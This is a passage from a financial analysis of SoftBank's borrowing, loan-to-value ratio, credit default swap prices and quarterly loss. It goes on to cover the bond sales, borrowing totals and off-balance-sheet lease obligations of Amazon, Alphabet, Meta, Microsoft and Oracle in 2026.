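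The dollar and euro bonds SoftBank announced on September 24 were junk bonds. One portion, $4.5 billion due in 2034, has a coupon of 9.75%, the highest SoftBank has paid on a bond, as 袁 (2026) reported in *孙正义的保险丝快断了*. A month earlier, Alphabet had sold a bond due in 2033 with a coupon of 5.2%. At that rate, SoftBank would pay about $205 million less a year on the 2034 portion alone.

SoftBank has borrowed more cheaply from Japanese households. In September it sold them yen bonds due in 2033 with a coupon of 4.75%. Lower interest rates in Japan explain part of the difference between the two coupons, but households also accepted a much smaller spread than sellers of SoftBank's credit default swaps now demand.

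SoftBank completed this refinancing less than two weeks before US stocks peaked on October 6. If it had waited, it would have needed to refinance about $26 billion by March, while investors were turning against AI borrowers. It now has more time, but it pays more to borrow and has already pledged some of its best assets.

### How far SoftBank's holdings can fall

SoftBank judges its financial safety mainly by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), its net debt divided by the value of its investments. At the end of June it had investments worth ¥83.11 trillion and net debt of ¥10.81 trillion, for an LTV of 13.0%. Its policy is to stay below 25% in normal times and never to exceed 35%, even in a crisis.

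If SoftBank's investments had halved in value while its debt stayed the same, its June LTV would have doubled to 26%. SoftBank has less room now than it did in June.

| | End of June | End of September | After October's OpenAI payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments (trillions of yen) | 83.1 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Net debt (trillions of yen) | 10.8 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| LTV | 13.0% | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| LTV if investments lose a quarter of their value | 17.3% | 21.2% | 23.6% |
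| LTV if investments lose half their value | 26.0% | 31.8% | 35.5% |
| Fall in value that would bring LTV to 25% | 48% | 36% | 29% |

*The September amounts follow from SoftBank's published LTV and net asset value of ¥59.8 trillion. The last column is an estimate that adds $10 billion to both investments and net debt and assumes no change in market prices since September.*

Most of the increase from June to September came from falling asset prices, since net debt grew by only about ¥0.5 trillion while the investments lost ¥12 trillion. OpenAI's recorded value per share didn't change, so the loss must have come from other holdings, probably mainly Arm. The same holdings accounted for most of the gain in the spring, when SoftBank's investments rose by more than 70% in three months.

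This makes Arm at least as important to SoftBank's LTV as OpenAI. If the OpenAI stake became worthless and everything else kept its value, LTV would rise from 17.7% to about 23%, still within the policy. But a collapse of OpenAI would almost certainly lower Arm's share price, because investors value Arm partly for its prospects in AI. If the rest of the portfolio also lost a quarter of its value, LTV would reach 31%.

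Further purchases would also bring LTV closer to the ceiling. SoftBank has agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.4 billion, and it has held early talks about buying Allied Universal, an American security company whose shares could cost up to $18 billion. If SoftBank borrowed the full price of both, LTV would be nearly 22%, and a further 13% fall in the value of its investments would raise LTV to the ceiling. Sharon Chen, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence whom 袁 cites, expected LTV to approach 25% if SoftBank bought Allied Universal or kept expanding its AI investments.

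The 25% ceiling is SoftBank's own policy, so crossing it would not in itself mean default. Goto wrote that the company could then sell assets, borrow against them or raise money on equity-like terms. He also called LTV "something we can directly control," but SoftBank controls only how much it borrows, while share prices determine the other half of the ratio.

### What the ratio leaves out

When SoftBank calculates its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), it subtracts its asset-backed borrowing from both its debt and the value of its holdings, according to a note in its annual report. If it borrowed $10 billion against OpenAI shares and used the money to repay an ordinary bank loan, its LTV would fall from the October estimate of 17.7% to 15.9%, even though it would owe as much as before.

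There is a reasonable case for this method. If the lender can claim only the pledged shares, SoftBank's loss on the loan is limited to those shares. But the more shares SoftBank pledges, the less is left for owners of its ordinary bonds, who are repaid from what remains after the secured lenders take their part.

SoftBank borrowed $15 billion against Arm and OpenAI shares between April and September. Including that debt raises the October estimate of its debt ratio to about 20%, and the ratio would pass 40% if its investments lost half their value. The actual ratio is higher than the 20% estimate, because SoftBank already had a loan against Arm shares before it borrowed another $5 billion against them.

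SoftBank also intends to keep the debt for its power plants and data centers out of LTV by using project loans, which would limit its loss to the money it puts in. But parent companies sometimes rescue projects they could legally abandon, and SoftBank has more reason to do so because the projects' main customer is OpenAI, in which it has invested $64.6 billion.

Rating agencies calculate LTV themselves and need not accept these exclusions. An agency that counts loans against pledged shares as debt will calculate a higher LTV than SoftBank does. On a call about SoftBank's October to December 2025 results, an investor said that agencies had recently described the company's remaining room as quite limited, and that its planned investments would take LTV very close to 25%. Goto answered that the policy had not changed and that SoftBank would also hold enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments.

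Cash is the more reassuring of the two measures. SoftBank had ¥5.0 trillion ($32 billion) of cash, easily sold investments and unused credit at the end of September, up from ¥2.3 trillion in June. It paid OpenAI $10 billion the next day, which left about $22 billion. Chen expected a net cash outflow of at least $6 billion for the fiscal year to March 2027. SoftBank is therefore unlikely to run out of money in the next few months, even if it can't get new loans.

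### The loss for July to September

On November 10, SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.1 trillion ($7.0 billion) for July to September, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). It was the company's first quarterly loss in nearly two years, and analysts had expected a small profit (Morningstar, 2026, *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss*).

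More than half of the loss came from power equipment. SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had told shareholders of the phone company in June that whoever moves first wins. SoftBank had followed that principle by reserving generating equipment for American data centers before it knew exactly what they would need, and had paid suppliers $9.5 billion by the end of September. It then changed its plans and recorded a $3.7 billion loss, including $2.9 billion in deposits it could not get back.

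서 cites a Financial Times report that SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of equipment, much of it small gas turbines. Small turbines arrive sooner, but large ones use less fuel, which matters more when a data center runs on them all day than when it uses them only in emergencies. Goto said SoftBank sometimes had to secure scarce equipment before finishing its checks. The company said that demand for data centers was higher than it had expected, and that savings elsewhere would far outweigh the cost of changing the orders.

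SoftBank spent billions on equipment it turned out not to want. Suppliers have promised up to $2.1 billion in discounts over ten years if it buys more from them, which would recover at most a little over half of the loss. SoftBank may still be right about demand, and a company that waits for certainty may end up with buildings but no power, as Oracle did in New Mexico.

Four days before the results, Elon Musk claimed on X that SoftBank had defaulted on its turbine orders. Goto called this completely untrue. The accounts give Goto's denial limited support, since paying to change a contract is different from failing to meet it. SoftBank also said the loss was unrelated to the Ohio campus.

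Rising interest costs are a more lasting problem than the turbines. The whole group's finance costs from April to September more than doubled from a year earlier, to ¥791 billion ($5.0 billion). Some of this will not recur, because SoftBank had to record the remaining fees on the bridge loan when it repaid the loan early. But the figure includes hardly any of the interest on the 9.75% bonds, which is $439 million a year.

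SoftBank's investment gains fell by more than half in the same six months, to ¥1.7 trillion. Intel shares produced ¥1.06 trillion of that. Borrowing for the OpenAI stake added to SoftBank's interest costs, but the stake produced no gain because SoftBank left its valuation unchanged.

### What the market charges for SoftBank's risk

The price of a five-year credit default swap (CDS) on SoftBank passed 400 basis points in the week that CoreWeave's bonds collapsed. On Monday, October 19, it reached 432, the highest since November 2022, according to 东方财富网's *软银信用风险飙至近四年最高！AI融资加剧压力 股价较6月高点腰斩* (2026). That was the highest price for any major Japanese company, more than 130 basis points above the carmaker Nissan, which was second.

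The price passed 500 on November 25 and reached about 585 on December 5, the highest since August 2009, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026). The latest rise followed news that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months.

| Date | CDS price (basis points) | Implied default risk per year | Implied risk over five years | Five-year risk if half the price is expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
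| October 19 | 432 | 7.2% | 31% | 17% |
| December 5 | 585 | 9.8% | 40% | 22% |

*Assumes a 40% recovery rate.*

The last column is probably more accurate, because CDS sellers charge more than enough to cover the losses they expect. Still, a default risk of about one in five is high for a company with $22 billion of available money and investments worth several times its net debt. Either investors think those investments could lose most of their value at the same time, or something besides default risk is raising the CDS price.

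Hedging may explain part of the rise in the cost of SoftBank's CDS. Investors cannot short OpenAI's shares on an exchange, so some who want protection against its failure may buy CDS on SoftBank instead. But 金融界's *软银AI豪赌告急！OpenAI失速引爆信用危机，软银CDS成本飙至2009年来最高* (2026) reported that SoftBank's dollar and yen bonds also fell in price as their spreads widened, which demand for CDS alone would not explain. Taketoshi Tsuchiya, the chief executive of Fujiwara Capital, thought wider spreads were unavoidable when the whole AI industry faced headwinds.

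On December 4, the bonds SoftBank sold to households in September had a spread of about 236 basis points over Japanese government bonds, the widest since the sale but less than half the CDS price. Many households hold such bonds until they mature, so the price may be slow to reflect bad news. If half the CDS price is expected loss, lenders to SoftBank would lose an average of about 2.9% a year to defaults. Households who bought at a spread of 2.36 percentage points would then earn less, on average, than they would have from government bonds.

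SoftBank's shares have fallen much more than its bonds. Around October 19 they were about 50% below their June high. They rose nearly 14% on November 10, before the results came out, and Kageyama reported that they were then down about a third over twelve months. The next morning they fell as much as 11% before recovering to a loss of 4.0%. By early December they were about 60% below the June high, roughly a fifth lower than around October 19.

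### The case for not selling

On October 14 David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to bet on many numbers and now bets only on red or black. Amir Anvarzadeh, another analyst, called the OpenAI investment Son's biggest bet yet and advised investors to short SoftBank's shares. James Athey, who manages bond investments at the British firm Marlborough, said the strategy was too aggressive and too concentrated, and that SoftBank would not be his first choice even among high-yield bonds.

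Gibson exaggerates if he means OpenAI alone, since it makes up roughly a quarter of SoftBank's investments. His claim is more accurate for AI as a whole. SoftBank's recent purchases include the chip designer Ampere and DigitalBridge, a firm that invests in data centers, and both should do well or badly for many of the same reasons as Arm and OpenAI.

Alex Clavel, who runs the company that manages the Vision Funds, answered the critics on the same day as Gibson's remark. He said SoftBank borrows largely because it does not want to sell assets it expects to keep rising. Goto makes the same argument in SoftBank Group's review, writing that the company's returns on Arm and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, were far higher than the cost of its debt.

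The argument is sound if the assets rise in value fast enough. If SoftBank borrows at 9.75% a year in 2026 and also borrows to pay the interest, it will owe a little more than double the original amount by 2034. Ignoring taxes, an asset it keeps by borrowing must therefore more than double in value over those eight years for keeping it to be better than selling it now. OpenAI's value could rise that much. In October it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its next fundraising, almost 50% above the value implied by SoftBank's accounts, although it had lowered its target from $1.4 trillion after some investors hesitated.

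But Clavel's answer is better for shareholders than for lenders. If OpenAI triples in value, bondholders still receive only 9.75% a year and shareholders keep the rest, but if it fails, both may lose. A lender would usually prefer SoftBank to sell some shares now and repay debt, even if that meant giving up a large gain. So Athey can reasonably refuse the bonds without knowing whether Son is right about AI.

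Timing is another weakness. Son's successes with Alibaba and Arm came from holding the investments for years, which SoftBank can do only while its lenders allow it. It has to pay interest on fixed dates, and if it puts off selling assets now, it may have to sell them later at a worse price.

### The retreat of 2022 and the options now

SoftBank has cut back in a crisis like this before. The Vision Funds lost about $17 billion from April to June 2022 and another $7.2 billion over the next three months, as technology shares fell around the world. Son cut new investment sharply, sold a large part of SoftBank's Alibaba stake and laid off about 150 people. In November he said he would stop presenting the quarterly results so he could concentrate on Arm. He did not resume heavy investing until 2023.

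That retreat worked partly because Alibaba's shares traded every day and their buyers did not need to share Son's view of the companies that were losing money. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so SoftBank would have to negotiate with a few large investors who would know that it needed cash. Selling at a discount would also cast doubt on the value of the shares it kept.

SoftBank is better placed than in 2022 in one respect, because Arm is now listed. SoftBank could sell some of its Arm shares, as long as they are not already pledged to lenders. But a large sale would push down the price of the shares it kept, so LTV would improve less than expected. If SoftBank sold ¥3 trillion of shares at the October estimate and used all the proceeds to repay debt, LTV would fall from 17.7% to 14.2%. If the sale also cut the value of its remaining assets by 10%, LTV would be 15.8%.

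Son showed little sign of cutting back on investment in autumn 2026. SoftBank's last known large step to raise cash from its holdings was the set of Intel contracts in September, before the selloff. It used the money to refinance its investment in OpenAI. In October it was considering buying Allied Universal and investing more in OpenAI.

OpenAI's talks with Gulf investors could help SoftBank indirectly. OpenAI has been discussing a new round of at least $30 billion with several funds, including MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in December. The money would go to OpenAI, but if the round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, SoftBank could record a gain of about $53 billion, and its estimated loan-to-value ratio would fall from 17.7% to about 16%. If SoftBank took part in the round, it would have to find more money.

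## Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the bond market

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earn far more than Oracle or SoftBank, but they now borrow too because their spending on data centers has outgrown the cash their businesses generate.

Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, 29% more than in the year before, according to Amazon (2026). Its net capex rose 82%, to $210.7 billion, so free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. In February, Amazon (2026) had reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025, down from $38.2 billion for 2024.

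Much of this gap does not show up in profits, as at Oracle. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion from July to September 2026, but its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In calculating its profit, it subtracted only $8.4 billion of depreciation.

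Part of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary. Customers' unpaid bills, tax payments, a growing stock of AI chips for sale and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash during the quarter. Without them, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion and free cash flow $8.4 billion. But Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion from October to December to meet its 2026 plan. Even if operating cash flow recovered to $59.7 billion, it would fall $3 billion to $13 billion short of that spending.

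### What each company spends and raises

Matt Brill manages investment-grade bonds at the investment firm Invesco. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), he listed the hyperscalers' bond sales for the year up to late November. He wrote that Microsoft had sold none, overlooking its $25 billion sale in October. The table includes that sale.

| | S&P rating | Planned capex | Free cash flow | Bonds sold in 2026 | Other funding |
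|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AA | 220 | −42.4 (year to September) | About 99 | Bank loan of 17.5, credit line of up to 80 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 195–205 | −9.1 (July–September) | About 80 | New shares, 12.4 in July–September |
| Meta | AA− | About 100 or more | Negative (July–September) | 25 | Debt in a separate project company |
| Microsoft | AAA | 170 | Positive (company forecast) | 25 | |

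*Billions of dollars. Microsoft's plan and forecast are for the year to June 2027, and the other capex figures are for 2026. Meta's capex is a rough estimate and its rating dates from October 2025.*

Amazon has borrowed the most. On March 10 it sold $37 billion of bonds in the United States, and another €14.5 billion in Europe that week. In June it agreed to borrow $17.5 billion from a group of banks led by Citigroup, days after a record C$14 billion bond sale in Canada. *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) put its total debt at more than $225 billion, 50% higher than a year before. A month later it sought at least $25 billion more from the bond market (Stanciuc, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, 2026).

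Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025. It planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and in July raised the plan to $220 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). It spent $75.9 billion from July to September, 华尔街见闻 reported.

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares from July to September, and it bought back none of its shares.

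Meta burned cash from July to September for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Its capex is harder to compare with the others'. Data from the fund manager Vanguard, published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, show that in July analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend $777 billion in 2026. Subtracting the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle leaves roughly $100 billion for Meta. The true figure is probably higher, because Microsoft's and Oracle's plans run into 2027, when both expect to spend more.

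Microsoft is the exception because it expects free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027 and, before October, had not sold bonds in the United States for more than nine years. Chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts on October 28 that Microsoft would look for more outside funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so," and the bond sale followed the next day.

### The deals after October 29

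Hyperscalers announced several large financings in the week of Microsoft's sale. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) put their total at more than $131 billion.

| Company | Financing | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Credit line for buying hardware | Up to 80 |
| Microsoft | Bonds in ten parts, with coupons from 4.85% to 6.35% | 25 |
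| Oracle | New shares | 10 |
| Oracle | Floating-rate bonds | 10 |
| Alphabet | €6 billion of bonds, with coupons from 3.7% to 5.25% | 6.7 |

Only about $42 billion of this was new bonds. Another $10 billion was new shares, and Amazon had not yet borrowed anything from its credit line. Oracle's new bonds would explain why Dubitsky put the company's debt in mid-November about $10 billion above the August figure.

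Amazon's credit line is unusual for the company, which had mostly relied on cash and ordinary bonds and had largely avoided joint ventures with investment firms and chips owned by other companies. The line is vendor financing, in which a buyer borrows to pay for equipment and the lender gets a claim on some of it. According to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026), Amazon has the option to borrow from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's filing did not say which equipment the lenders could claim.

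If Amazon borrowed the whole $80 billion evenly over those seven quarters, it would raise about $11 billion a quarter, enough to cover 15% of its capex at the July to September rate. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said the company was working with partners to balance some of its cash flow while it expanded.

Vendor financing can attract lenders who want collateral, but like SoftBank's share-backed loans, it would leave less for ordinary bondholders in a default. A borrower rated AA is unlikely to default, and AI chips lose value so quickly that the hardware might not be worth much by the time it did.

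### What the borrowing totals count

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $182 billion to more than $680 billion. Most of them are compatible because they cover different borrowers, types of debt and months.

*Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) has the narrowest count, $182 billion of bonds sold by the five hyperscalers in the US market by October 30, compared with $93.3 billion in all of 2025. Brill's figures agree. His dollar totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add up to $158 billion, or $183 billion with Microsoft's sale.

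Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, counted $223 billion in bond sales by early September, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026). Sales in other currencies account for most of the difference between his total and the previous one. According to Brill, Amazon and Alphabet sold about $71 billion in foreign currencies, which would bring the five companies' total to $229 billion before Microsoft's sale and $254 billion after it.

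The Bank of England's forecast of more than $305 billion is for the whole year. The hyperscalers would need to sell about $51 billion more to reach it, and Oracle's November bonds account for $10 billion of that. The forecast may also include SpaceX, which S&P counts as a hyperscaler and which sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026.

Wider totals also include companies that sell to the hyperscalers, build for them or compete with them. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $313 billion for cloud giants and data center developers. An AFP article in The Straits Times put borrowing by the whole technology sector at about $500 billion in the nine months from January. Nvidia and Salesforce each sold $25 billion of bonds. Salesforce is mainly a software company, so some of the $500 billion may have little to do with data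 centers.

The two largest totals cover AI-related debt from borrowers in any industry. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported a market estimate of $599 billion and a separate Federal Reserve figure of more than $680 billion. The Federal Reserve counted $130 billion for all of 2023.

| Total (billions of dollars) | Borrowers | Kinds of debt | Period in 2026 |
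|---|---|---|---|
| 182 (Atkins) | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Bonds sold in the US market | To October 30 |
| 223 (Jefferies) | Hyperscalers | Bonds, probably in all currencies | To early September |
| Over 305 (Bank of England) | Largest cloud companies | Bonds | Whole year, forecast |
| Over 313 (Bloomberg) | Cloud giants and data center developers | Mainly bonds | To late October |
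| About 500 (AFP) | Technology sector | Debt of all kinds | January to September |
| 599 (market estimate) | AI-related borrowers | Investment-grade and probably junk debt | Published November 28 |
| Over 680 (Federal Reserve) | Borrowers related to advanced computing | Public bonds and some private ones | To October |

The Federal Reserve's total to October is higher than an estimate published in late November, but the two use different definitions, and EconoTimes warns against treating one as part of the other. The Federal Reserve includes "Rule 144A" bonds, which companies can sell to large institutions without full public registration, but leaves out sales that a borrower negotiates privately with a few investors.

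If the Federal Reserve counts only securities, its figure also leaves out ordinary bank loans, such as Amazon's $17.5 billion loan and the $18 billion for Project Jupiter. Even the largest total may therefore understate AI borrowing as a whole, though it is almost three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have borrowed.

### What lenders charge for so many bonds

Microsoft paid much more to borrow for ten years in 2026 than in 2017 because Treasury yields had risen, not because lenders thought it was a worse risk. In 2017 it sold ten-year bonds with a coupon of 3.3%, at a spread of 85 basis points over Treasuries. In October 2026 the coupon was 5.55% and the spread was 65 basis points, so the coupon had risen by less than Treasury yields.

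A company that sells a lot of bonds usually has to offer buyers a little more yield than its existing bonds pay, a difference called the new-issue concession. Microsoft's new 30-year bonds had a spread of 95 basis points, while its old bonds due in 2057 were trading at 74, according to Atkins. The true concession is probably smaller than that 21-basis-point gap. The old bonds have a coupon of only 4.5%, so they cost about 78 cents on the dollar, and some buyers accept a lower yield when they have less money at stake in a default.

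A concession of 20 basis points on all $25 billion would cost Microsoft $50 million a year, a negligible amount for the company. Owners of its older bonds lost more. The spread on the 2057 bonds widened by about 15 basis points during October, enough on its own to cut their price by about 2%.

Investors ordered more than four times as many of the new bonds as Microsoft was selling, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want, expecting to receive only part. But it was strong enough to improve Microsoft's terms. Bankers first suggested a spread of about 135 basis points on the 40-year bonds, roughly what Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower credit ratings, paid. If the 40-year bonds carry the sale's highest coupon, 6.35%, the final spread was about 105 basis points.

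Many funds also limit how much they lend to one company. A $10 billion bond fund with a 3% limit, for example, can hold no more than $300 million of Amazon's bonds. Once it reaches that limit, it has to sell old Amazon bonds to buy new ones, even if its manager is confident Amazon will repay. Such sales lower the old bonds' prices and raise their yields, which Amazon then has to match on its next bond.

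Amazon's $25 billion bond sale, apparently in July, got the coolest reception for any hyperscaler since Meta's sale the previous October, according to Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*. Investors were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to make room for new ones. Dina thought this reflected a lack of space rather than a loss of confidence. By then, hyperscalers had supplied 11% of the year's investment-grade bonds in the United States, up from 6% in 2025 and 2% in 2024.

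Borrowing abroad is one way around these limits, because it reaches funds that own few hyperscaler bonds, but it may not be much cheaper. Euro interest rates are lower than dollar rates, which helps explain Alphabet's 3.7% coupon, but a company that needs dollars loses most of that advantage when it hedges against exchange-rate changes.

Meta appears to pay a much higher rate than Alphabet. AFP reported that Meta had to offer more than 7% a year, while Alphabet sold seven-year bonds in August, due in 2033, with a coupon of 5.2%. Lenders usually want a higher yield for a longer bond, and a yield above 7% would fit a Meta bond of 30 years or more. Microsoft's coupons were 5.20% on its five-year bonds and 6.25% on its 30-year bonds, so maturity alone could explain more than half of the gap between Alphabet and Meta.

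But lenders charge Meta more for its risk. Credit default swaps on Meta cost 116 basis points in late October, compared with 54 for Microsoft and about 275 for Oracle, according to InternetUA. If half the price covers expected losses, as Berndt and colleagues found for technology companies, Meta has about a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. Even that seems high for a company with Meta's profits, so hedging has probably pushed up the price.

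### Whether AI borrowing raises Treasury yields

AFP also reported a claim by Mark Malek, chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, that technology companies are drawing buyers away from US government bonds. He said that someone who would otherwise buy a Treasury bond might buy Microsoft's instead. The government would then have to offer a higher yield to find another buyer, which could help explain why ten-year yields passed 5.3%.

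Pension funds and insurers choose between long Treasuries and long bonds from highly rated companies, so a large supply of one should affect the price of the other. Wood made a similar argument, that technology companies now compete with governments for long-term money. Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group estimated that AI accounted for 25% of all corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years earlier.

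But the likely effect is small. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of federal debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points. AI debt of $680 billion is a little over 2% of US GDP. If it affects rates as much as government debt does, it would add about 0.04 percentage points to yields. Even an effect five times as large would account for only 0.2 percentage points of a 5.3% yield.

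Inflation is a better explanation for the rise in yields. AFP attributed the inflation to the war against Iran and high energy prices. Investors who expect prices to rise faster want a higher yield to compensate, and they also expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates. On October 14, the September inflation figures pushed the ten-year yield back above 5.30% within hours, with no comparable news about bond sales.

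Yields then fell while AI companies kept borrowing. Malek had used Microsoft as his example more than three weeks before the company sold any bonds, and by the day of the sale the ten-year Treasury yield was down to about 4.90%. The fall shows that fear and inflation can move Treasury yields much further in a month than a $25 billion bond sale does. It does not refute Malek's argument, because frightened investors were moving from AI companies into Treasuries, the same substitution in reverse.

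Hedge funds held a record 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025, and their share has since fallen. They trade much faster than pension funds, and their selling could also have raised yields, regardless of how much technology companies borrowed.

Spending on AI may raise interest rates more than the bonds that fund it. Wood estimated that AI investment accounted for nearly 48% of US economic growth in the year to June 2026. Building data centers uses workers, chips, copper and electricity that other buyers also want, which would push up prices even if Amazon paid for everything in cash. Della Fave, by contrast, thought AI debt itself would keep yields high even if the war and oil prices stabilized.

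Spreads show the effect of AI borrowing more clearly than yields do, since inflation should affect spreads much less. Wood noted that spreads on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta bonds had widened, so investors wanted a higher premium for holding these companies' debt in particular. The average spread on US investment-grade bonds was still below 80 basis points in late November, according to Brill, so the pressure had not extended far to other companies.

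### Spare capacity or a crowded market

This borrowing can be read as strong companies using credit they could have used years ago. Brill calculated that hyperscalers' debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA had risen by $323 billion. They had added only about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of annual EBITDA. Oracle's debt is about 4.3 times its EBITDA.

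The companies also spend very little of their cash on interest. Dina reported that the five hyperscalers together paid about $10 billion in interest in 2025. Another $300 billion of debt at 5.5% would add $16.5 billion a year, about a tenth of Amazon's annual operating cash flow.

Amazon also has evidence that its spending brings in customers. Revenue at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, and the unit's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Chief executive Andy Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. But Amazon, like Oracle, has yet to record much of the depreciation from this spending.

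The other reading is that the companies can afford the debt, but investors demand higher yields to buy so much of it. The concessions, the tepid demand at the July sale, the wider spreads and the search for new kinds of lender all support this reading. A company that could sell unlimited bonds at a good price would have little reason to offer its hardware as collateral, or to stop buying back shares and start selling them.

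Brill's behavior supports this second reading. He thinks hyperscalers' earnings may support more debt and says current yields could be a "generational opportunity." But he is keeping money in reserve because he expects bonds to get cheaper as more borrowers compete for investors' money. If many bond managers wait for the same reason, prices will fall even if none expects a default. Invesco buys these bonds, so he also benefits if borrowers believe they must pay more.

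The two readings are compatible, because one is about whether the companies can repay and the other is about what they must pay to borrow. Both are well supported. Lenders were charging more because of the volume of borrowing, but they were still willing to lend. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds easily on October 29, and the spreads on those bonds were only 2 to 3 basis points wider the next day, after bad news from Amazon and Intel.

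Higher interest rates matter more to weaker borrowers. If a pension fund can get 6.25% from Microsoft for 30 years, it will want much more from Oracle, and a junk-rated neocloud may not be able to offer enough. An extra half percentage point on $300 billion of new debt would cost the five hyperscalers $1.5 billion a year. Amazon's share of that would be a minor expense, but the same competition for lenders could leave CoreWeave unable to borrow.

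### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasters expect more borrowing in 2027, but their figures differ widely. Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion that year, AFP reported. Comparable borrowing in 2026 would total about $670 billion at the pace of the first nine months. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to hit a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

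The forecasts probably differ by $1 trillion mostly because they measure different things. Brill's figure is hyperscalers' cash shortfall after capex. Goldman's appears to count all new debt from a much larger group, which would include chipmakers, neoclouds and data center developers. A company that sells a $10 billion bond to repay an old one also adds $10 billion to total borrowing without increasing its debt. Besides covering their cash shortfall, hyperscalers must pay dividends and repay maturing debt, so they will probably borrow more than $200 billion unless they draw down their savings or sell more shares.

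The forecasts also depend on capex. The Vanguard data show analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend $1.08 trillion in 2027, 39% more than in 2026, and then between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion a year until 2030. If capex levels off as forecast while earnings keep growing, borrowing should fall after 2027, as Brill expects. He assumes EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029.

The companies' own plans also show spending rising in 2027. Amazon expects to spend significantly more than in 2026, and Microsoft says its spending will accelerate. ServerNews reports that Alphabet plans to raise its spending from $205 billion one year to $300 billion the next, but it dates these plans a year too late.

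Small errors in these forecasts would change borrowing a lot. If capex is $1.08 trillion and the shortfall is $200 billion, the five companies' operations must bring in about $880 billion. If they bring in 10% less, the shortfall rises 44%, to $288 billion. Capex could also exceed expectations, as it did when Amazon raised its 2026 plan by $20 billion in July, or fall below them, as it did when Microsoft later cut its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion. Companies can also postpone spending when borrowing gets expensive, unless they have already promised the money to landlords and suppliers.

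## Data-center obligations kept off balance sheets

By late November 2026, Oracle, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet had signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer on the investment site Second Order. That is about five times what the companies raised from bonds during the year, and none of it appeared on their balance sheets.

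Companies keep data-center obligations off their balance sheets in two main ways. They can sign long leases on buildings that landlords have not finished. They can also help set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), owned mostly by outside investors, that borrows money to build a data center the company promises to rent. The two methods overlap, because a company that rents from an SPV also signs a lease.

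### Leases that have not begun

Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, a tenant records a liability on the day the landlord makes the property available, regardless of when the lease was signed. If a company signs a lease in 2026 for a building that opens in 2029, it discloses the lease only in the notes to its accounts until 2029.

The rule makes some sense because the tenant has nothing to use before the handover and usually owes no rent until then. If the landlord never finishes, the tenant may never owe any. Johnathan Owen, who manages bond investments at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company would not want to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet and earns it nothing. But some tenants do pay earlier. Oracle reportedly pays a reduced rent on its New Mexico data center during development.

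The amount in the notes is the sum of all future payments. When the lease begins, the company records their present value, which is lower because money due in ten years is worth less than money due now. For a lease that requires $100 billion in equal payments over 15 years, the company would record a liability of about $65 billion at an interest rate of 6%.

| Company | Leases not yet begun (billions of dollars) | Date | When they begin |
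|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 356 | September 30, 2026 | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Microsoft | 329 | June 30, 2026 | Mid-2026 to mid-2033 |
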